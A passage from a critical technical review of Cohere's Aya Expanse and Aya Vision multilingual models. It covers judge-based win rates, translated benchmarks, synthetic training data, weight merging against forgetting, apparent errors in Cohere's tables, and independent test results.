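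A rough calculation from the number of prompts, which is not Cohere's, gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points for a win rate near 50% in one language. For the average of 23 languages it would be 0.9 points if each language had its own prompts. All of them share translations of the same 500, so the true margin is larger, and the 51.8% against Gemma 2 27B may not be distinguishable from half. (Any ties would make Aya's lead wider.)

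The choice of judge affects the win rates more than sampling error does. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4o, favoured Aya Expanse by up to 10 points more, and would have put the 8B model's win rate over Gemma 2 9B at about 70%. Cohere rightly reported the lower GPT-4o figures. A 10-point difference between two judges from the same company is larger than any of the 32B model's leads except the one over Mixtral.

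There is also a risk that training fitted the model to the judge's preferences. Cohere's reward model chose the training answers, and in the earlier preference study the lab's reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.3% of comparisons. A model trained to score well with one is likely to score well with the other, whether or not people would prefer its answers.

Win rates were higher on a second, easier set of prompts called Dolly, at 83.9% against Llama 3.1 8B and 89.9% against Mixtral. Cohere acknowledges that it trained on instructions from the same source, so these figures are weaker evidence.

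### Translated prompts

Other researchers have also used m-ArenaHard. *Tower+* (2025), a study of translation models, used it in five languages. But it relies on machine translation, which is a weak foundation for a multilingual test. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) cites evidence that leading language models now translate better than Google Translate in every language pair tested. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), translation errors were associated with drops in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points. *MultiLoKo* (2025) found that machine-translated questions lowered models' scores by 2 to 34% compared with human translations.

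Those figures come from tests with fixed answers. In a win-rate comparison, both models receive the same faulty prompt, so the errors don't necessarily favour either. The errors could help Aya if training on machine-translated prompts, which the lab used in its arbitrage and preference studies, has made it better at interpreting garbled prompts.

*MultiLoKo* also points out that translated questions keep their English-centred content, which a better translator wouldn't fix. A Turkish version of an American user's request is weak evidence of what people in Turkey ask. Cohere also used INCLUDE, a benchmark of regional knowledge, but only to compare Aya Expanse with Aya 23. The smaller Aya Expanse model gained 3.2 points and the larger one 5.7, less than their gains of 5.6 and 9.0 on Global-MMLU.

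### Knowledge, maths and translation

On Global-MMLU, Aya Expanse trails Qwen 2.5 by 9.1 points at the smaller size and 8.1 at the larger. Yet it had the higher win rate when GPT-4o judged the two models' answers. These results are compatible because preference training mainly changes how a model answers. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, preference training moved the average score on a similar exam by at most 0.3 points. For someone who needs correct facts, the exam score matters more than the win rate.

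Aya Expanse leads its size class in maths and translation. Most of the translation lead predates Aya Expanse, since Aya 23 35B had already scored 93.1. The maths lead is less certain because scores on the maths test depend heavily on how it is run. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that changing only the rule for extracting the final answer raised the Bengali score of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 45.2% to 86.4%. Cohere gives Gemma 2 27B a score of 61.5%, whereas Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 68.0% for that model before fine-tuning. Using Google's figure would cut the lead of Aya Expanse 32B, which scored 73.4%, from 11.9 points to 5.4.

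### Independent tests and newer models

The best outside support for the new recipe comes from *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), which tests how well models follow instructions in 30 languages. Aya 23 8B averaged 36.4, Aya Expanse 8B 49.2 and Aya Expanse 32B 62.7. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 37.9. It beat Aya Expanse 8B in English, 71.4 to 65.1, but trailed it by 37.5 points in Arabic and 27.7 in Hebrew. Llama also led in several languages that Aya doesn't officially support, including Bengali and Hungarian. One would expect this pattern from a model that concentrates on 23 languages, and it doesn't depend on Cohere's choice of prompts.

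Newer open models soon overtook Aya Expanse in areas other than translation, where Aya Expanse had better results in *Hearing to Translate*. Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, five months after Aya Expanse. On the original version of the maths test, Gemma 3 27B averages about 91% in the seven languages that Cohere uses, against 73.4% for Aya Expanse 32B. The set-ups differ, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap. On a shorter version of Global-MMLU, Google reports 75.7% for Gemma 3 27B before fine-tuning and 69.4% for Gemma 2 27B, which had already beaten Aya Expanse in Cohere's tests.

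Comparisons from 2026 test later models. *JudgeArena* (2026) ranks eight small open models on a revised m-ArenaHard with localised prompts, and gives a margin of error for each score. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.42 in Arabic and 0.58 in Chinese, while Tiny Aya, which is about a third of its size, scored 0.04 and 0.13. Chen and Jumelet included Google's Gemma 4 in their grammar test. Neither comparison includes Aya Expanse, so the gap between it and current open models has to be inferred from older results against Gemma 3.

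## Aya Vision: adding images without losing text ability

In March 2025, Cohere followed Aya Expanse with Aya Vision, which answers questions about photographs, charts, documents and screenshots in the same 23 languages. Cohere announced in *Our Groundbreaking Multimodal Model, Aya Vision, is Here!* that it outperformed the leading open-weight models on key language and image benchmarks. Building it was difficult because few training examples pair images with text in languages other than English, and most of the English ones have very short answers. Training on images also tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. This put at risk the text skills that the lab had spent two years improving.

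### Making the training data

Cohere's technical report of May 2025 describes how the team built the training data from 2.29 million public English examples. One of them is a photograph with the question "What kind of beverage is in the french press?" and the answer "Coffee". It went through four steps:

1. A teacher model, which Cohere doesn't name, received the image, the question and the correct answer, and wrote a fuller reply. It mentioned the dark liquid, a spoon beside the pot and the cosy setting, and concluded that the drink was coffee. Over the whole collection, this step raised the average answer from 14.2 words to 100.1.
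2. A keyword search flagged refusals and repeated phrases. Command R+ then compared each new answer with the original, and the team discarded the 3.2% that it marked as wrong.
3. NLLB, a translation model from Meta, translated samples of the English examples into the other 22 languages. Its Chinese version of the question asked what drink was in the "French media", and the answer described a French printing machine full of dark liquid.
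4. Command R+ rewrote the translation with the English original beside it, which turned the printing machine back into a coffee pot.

The last step raised an automatic quality score for the translations from 0.7455 to 0.8293 on a scale from 0 to 1. Traditional Chinese rose from 0.44 to 0.80, which accounts for nearly a fifth of the average improvement, while Hindi rose only from 0.700 to 0.712.

The published samples also contain some uncaught errors, though a few samples can't show how common such errors are. The repaired Chinese question asks what people *usually* brew in a French press, which a model could answer without the picture. In a sample with a diagram of the heart, the mitral valve became "the centre of the heart". The filter in step 2 checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning can pass. One sample geometry solution treats the wrong side as the hypotenuse and gives the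 real hypotenuse two different lengths, yet reaches the correct answer of 13.9.

Translating the questions leaves any text inside the images in English. So for five datasets of charts, tables and rendered text, the team translated the source files and regenerated the images from them.

In the final mixture, 35% of the examples were multilingual, 31% were rewritten English ones and 34% kept their original short answers. The team kept the short answers because some benchmarks count only one form of a correct answer, so 0.5 is marked wrong if the listed answer is 1/2. When the multilingual share was raised to 67%, the model's win rate on questions about images fell by 2.7 points. Cohere attributes the drop to repeating scarce examples and leaving out English examples that were more varied, though it is small enough to be chance.

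### Architecture and training

Aya Vision has three parts. The image encoder, Google's SigLIP 2, divides an image into small square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. The connector, a two-layer network, converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image as extra tokens in the prompt. The larger Aya Vision model uses Aya Expanse 32B as its language model, and the smaller one uses Command R7B, trained further with the Aya Expanse recipe.

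The encoder accepts only small images of a fixed size, so the software cuts a large image into as many as 12 tiles. It adds a thumbnail, a shrunken copy of the whole image, to preserve the overall layout. In the 32B model each tile is 512 pixels wide and each patch is 16, which gives

$$\frac{512}{16} \times \frac{512}{16} = 1{,}024 \text{ patches per tile}$$

The model combines each block of 2 × 2 patches into one token, leaving 256 tokens per tile. Twelve tiles and a thumbnail therefore take up 13 × 256 = 3,328 tokens, about a fifth of the model's 16,000-token context. Without this step, they would take up 13,312 tokens and leave little room for anything else.

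The 8B model has smaller tiles of 169 tokens each, or 2,197 in all. Cohere Labs gives the same figures on the model card for the 32B version, so either the card or the technical report is wrong about the larger model.

Training had two stages. In the first, the team froze the weights of the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector. The examples were mostly English image captions, with 14% from the new multilingual data. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning on about 10 million examples, the team kept the encoder frozen but trained the connector and the language model together. Forgetting can happen only in this stage, because the language model's weights don't change in the first.

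### Merging the model with its earlier self

The usual protection against forgetting is to mix text-only examples into the image training. Cohere instead used weighted averaging, as it had for Aya Expanse, this time to combine the language model's weights from before and after that training:

$$W = \alpha W_{\text{image}} + (1 - \alpha) W_{\text{text}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.4$$

The text-only model has no encoder or connector, so the merged model takes both unchanged from the image-trained one. The formula is easier to interpret when rearranged:

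$$W = W_{\text{text}} + \alpha \,(W_{\text{image}} - W_{\text{text}})$$

The merged model is the original language model plus 40% of every change that image training made.

Based on earlier research on merging, Cohere hypothesized that this works only because one model began as a copy of the other, and the results agree with that. Two networks trained from different random starting points can store the same skill in different places, so averaging them would blend unrelated weights. When the models share a starting point, each weight still has roughly the same role in both.

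The team expected merging to restore text ability, but it also improved the answers about images. Cohere measured this by the 8B model's win rate against Pangea-7B, an open model that handles images in 39 languages. Trained on existing public data, Aya Vision won 40.9% of comparisons. The new data raised this to 58.1%, and merging raised it to 70.0%. (Cohere's advertised 20.5% gain from merging is the relative increase from 58.1% to 70.0%.) The 32B model reached 79.1%, but it has a different starting model and a higher-resolution image encoder, so size may not explain all of the increase.

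Surprisingly, removing 60% of what the model learned from images made it better at discussing them. A likely reason is that the judge's scores depend on good writing as well as accurate description, and the original language model wrote better.

Cohere also compared merging with the usual remedy. The table shows win rates over Pangea-7B in seven languages. The figures for merging are approximate.

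| Training of the 8B model | Image questions (%) | Text questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No text-only data | 51.6 | 50.2 |
| 10% text-only data | 55.7 | 74.3 |
| 30% text-only data | 54.4 | 75.8 |
| No text-only data, then merging | about 70 | about 75 |

Text-only data restored text ability about as well as merging did, so merging's advantage is in the image answers. That gain could be anywhere from 12 to 18 points, because the report gives both 58.1% and 51.6% for what appears to be the same unmerged model. Cohere didn't test text-only data and merging together. In *TowerVision*, Viveiros, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) relied on text-only data for a similar set of multilingual models and found that a share of about 20% gave the best balance.

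Cohere measured the remaining forgetting by comparing each finished model with the language model it was built from, using the text prompts of m-ArenaHard. Aya Vision 8B fell by 5.9%, Pangea-7B by 16.4%, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-VL-7B by 22.1% and Molmo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, by 44.1%. The report doesn't define these percentages. If they are wins minus losses, Aya Vision won about 47 comparisons with its original language model for every 53 it lost, a small decline for a model that gained the ability to use images.

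### Results on Cohere's own tests

Cohere built two sets of open-ended image questions, AyaVisionBench and m-WildVision. AyaVisionBench has 135 questions in each language, 15 for each of nine kinds of task. A model wrote the questions and people reviewed them. People also corrected the Google translations, a step Cohere doesn't describe for m-ArenaHard. The images come from the test portions of a public collection that also supplied much of Aya Vision's training data, so the images were new to the model but the kinds of image and task were familiar. m-WildVision is a translation of an existing English set drawn from real users' conversations with image models.

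Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the answers to both. The table lists the 32B model's wins and losses, excluding ties, against three models more than twice its size. The last column gives each larger model's average over six other image benchmarks, on which Aya Vision 32B averages 52.8.

| Rival | AyaVisionBench (%) | m-WildVision (%) | Text, m-ArenaHard (%) | Rival's benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
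| Molmo-72B | 61.2 to 32.9 | 68.8 to 27.0 | 77.3 to 22.4 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 65.9 to 26.9 | 73.0 to 23.6 | 43.2 to 56.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 48.5 to 44.8 | 53.3 to 42.9 | 50.9 to 48.8 | 59.7 |

Aya Vision has large leads over Molmo and Llama on image tasks, although Llama is clearly ahead on text. Its lead over Qwen on AyaVisionBench is only 3.7 points. The margin of error is more than the 3.4 points a simple calculation gives, because the benchmark, like m-ArenaHard, uses the same questions in every language.

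The breakdown by language gives another reason to doubt that lead. On m-WildVision, the 32B model does best against Qwen in Hindi, Greek and Hebrew and worst in English, but on AyaVisionBench it does worst in those three languages and best in English, where it wins by 62.7% to 24.6%. The text results and the 8B model's results against the smaller Qwen both follow the m-WildVision pattern. Someone may have swapped the wins and losses in this column of the table, in which case Qwen won by 48.5% to 44.8%. The published figures can't settle whether this happened, but the doubt makes this win weak evidence for the 32B model.

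The 8B model's results contain a plainer mistake. In 13 of the 23 languages, the AyaVisionBench table gives the same win, loss and tie figures against Qwen-2.5-VL-7B as against Mistral's Pixtral-12B, which can't be a coincidence. The averages, 52.7% wins over Qwen and 49.6% over Pixtral, include the repeated figures, so at least one average is wrong.

Among the languages without this problem, the 8B model beat Qwen-2.5-VL-7B in Hindi, by 69.4% to 21.6%. It lost in English, by 31.3% to 48.5%, so even in 2025 someone who worked only in English had little reason to choose it.

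### Benchmarks with fixed answers

Aya Vision does less well on tests that a program can mark. The 32B model trails Qwen-2.5-VL-72B by 6.9 points on average. Cohere writes that the model beats Molmo-72B on every academic benchmark except xMMMU, a set of university-level questions. But the table in the same report shows that it also loses on Kaleidoscope, a collection of exam questions in 18 languages, where it scores 41.7% and Molmo scores 50.3%.

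The average also makes Aya Vision look stronger because one of the six tests, xChatBench, is a chat test scored by a language model. Without it, Molmo-72B averages 49.8 and Aya Vision 32B averages 49.3.

On academic text benchmarks, the 32B model ranks last of the four large models, with an average of 64.8 against 74.1 for Qwen. It is barely ahead of the 8B version, whose average of 64.4 is the highest among the smaller models.

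Cohere argues that these benchmarks are a poor guide to performance in real use. They require a multiple-choice letter or a short answer in a set form, and can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. Earlier studies had also found that scores on them correlate only weakly with performance on open-ended tasks. The argument is somewhat convincing, since few people ask an assistant multiple-choice questions about their images.

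But Cohere's preferred alternative depends on one judge and largely on tests that Cohere made. The team chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge after it proved more accurate than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a translated test of judging in eight languages. Such judges still vary widely in accuracy. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested them in 25 languages and found accuracies of 81.3% for GPT-5, 56.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 40.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Cohere describes Aya Vision's conversation as "preferred by humans", but its report contains no human ratings of the model's answers.

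Cohere's instructions told the judge to put accuracy first and then consider qualities such as depth and level of detail. The data pipeline had trained Aya Vision to give long, detailed answers, so it was well suited to this judge. (The instructions also said to ignore length, which is easier to ask for than to get.)

One of Cohere's own experiments is the best evidence that win rates can miss improvements. Replacing an older image encoder with SigLIP 2 made the model better at extracting information from images, raising its average on six image benchmarks from 57.1% to 60.9%, but had no visible effect on the win rate. The benchmarks are probably a better guide than win rates to how well a model reads an invoice or a chart.

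On xChatBench, which Pangea's developers made, Aya Vision 32B scored 70.1 and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B scored 71.1. These scores are consistent with the two models being about equally good at conversation, which would still be notable because Aya Vision 32B is less than half the size.

### No safety results

Neither the technical report, including its appendices, nor the 32B model card gives any safety results. Aya Expanse had the same gap, and images add new risks, since a harmful request can be written inside a picture. Merging also changes the weights that determine when a model refuses, and Cohere doesn't report whether the model still refuses harmful requests afterward. Suitable tests now exist, such as *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which covers ten languages and separates cases where the harm is mainly in the image from those where it is in the text.

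### Tests by other researchers

Most outside results are for the 8B model, and they are less favourable than Cohere's. In October 2025, Viveiros and colleagues, who were building a rival model, compared the 8B model with Qwen-2.5-VL-7B and Google's Gemma 3. Aya Vision scored far below Qwen at reading text in images, with 61.0% against 84.5% on an English test and 46.3% against 78.6% on a multilingual one. On ALM-Bench, which asks about images from different cultures, it scored 77.3% across 23 languages, against 83.6% for Qwen and 80.0% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

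Aya Vision did much better at translating image captions from English. It scored 94.4 for Czech, against 83.9 for Qwen, and also led in German and French. But a translator can handle most captions without the picture. On a test with ambiguous English words that only the image can resolve, like the "press" in "French press", Aya Vision trailed Qwen in German, Russian and Chinese and tied it in French. Its strength in translation seems to come more from the language model than from its use of images.

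*Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) tested models on ALM-Bench in 39 languages, including some outside the 23 that Aya Vision supports. Aya Vision 8B averaged 55.1% in languages other than English, below Pangea-7B's 59.9%, although Aya Vision had won 70% of Cohere's comparisons with Pangea. The choice of languages partly explains the different results. Aya Vision scored 8.8% in Amharic, which it doesn't support, but beat Pangea in the supported languages Czech and Dutch.

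The harshest result is also the most recent. Manea, Libovický and Rösch (2026), in *MultiInpaintCOCO*, tested whether models notice small details, using 953 pairs of images that differ in one object. One image might show a man feeding an elephant over a fence, and the other the same man feeding a giraffe. The model has to match captions to images in eight comparisons, and a pair counts only if all eight are right. These are the averages over 14 languages:

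| Model | Pairs fully correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Aya Vision 8B | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 59.6 |
| Qwen 3 VL 8B | 67.2 |

Two of the languages, Azerbaijani and Slovak, are not among the 23 that Aya Vision supports. Leaving them out raises its average only to 36.4%, against 62.2% for Qwen 2.5 VL 7B. Each comparison appears in both orders, so a model that tends to pick the first option will also fail. Some of the gap may therefore reflect that tendency instead of difficulty interpreting images. Aya Vision was also clearly better in English (49.6%) than in any other language, which is disappointing for a model designed to be multilingual.

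There is less outside evidence on the 32B model. In *MUNIChus* (2026), a test of writing captions for news photographs in nine languages, it scored 25.2 and the 8B model scored 17.4 on a measure of overlap with the published captions. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) used AyaVisionBench to test models for Southeast Asia. Annotators translated the benchmark's 135 questions into Thai, Malay, Filipino, Tamil, Chinese and Burmese by correcting machine drafts.
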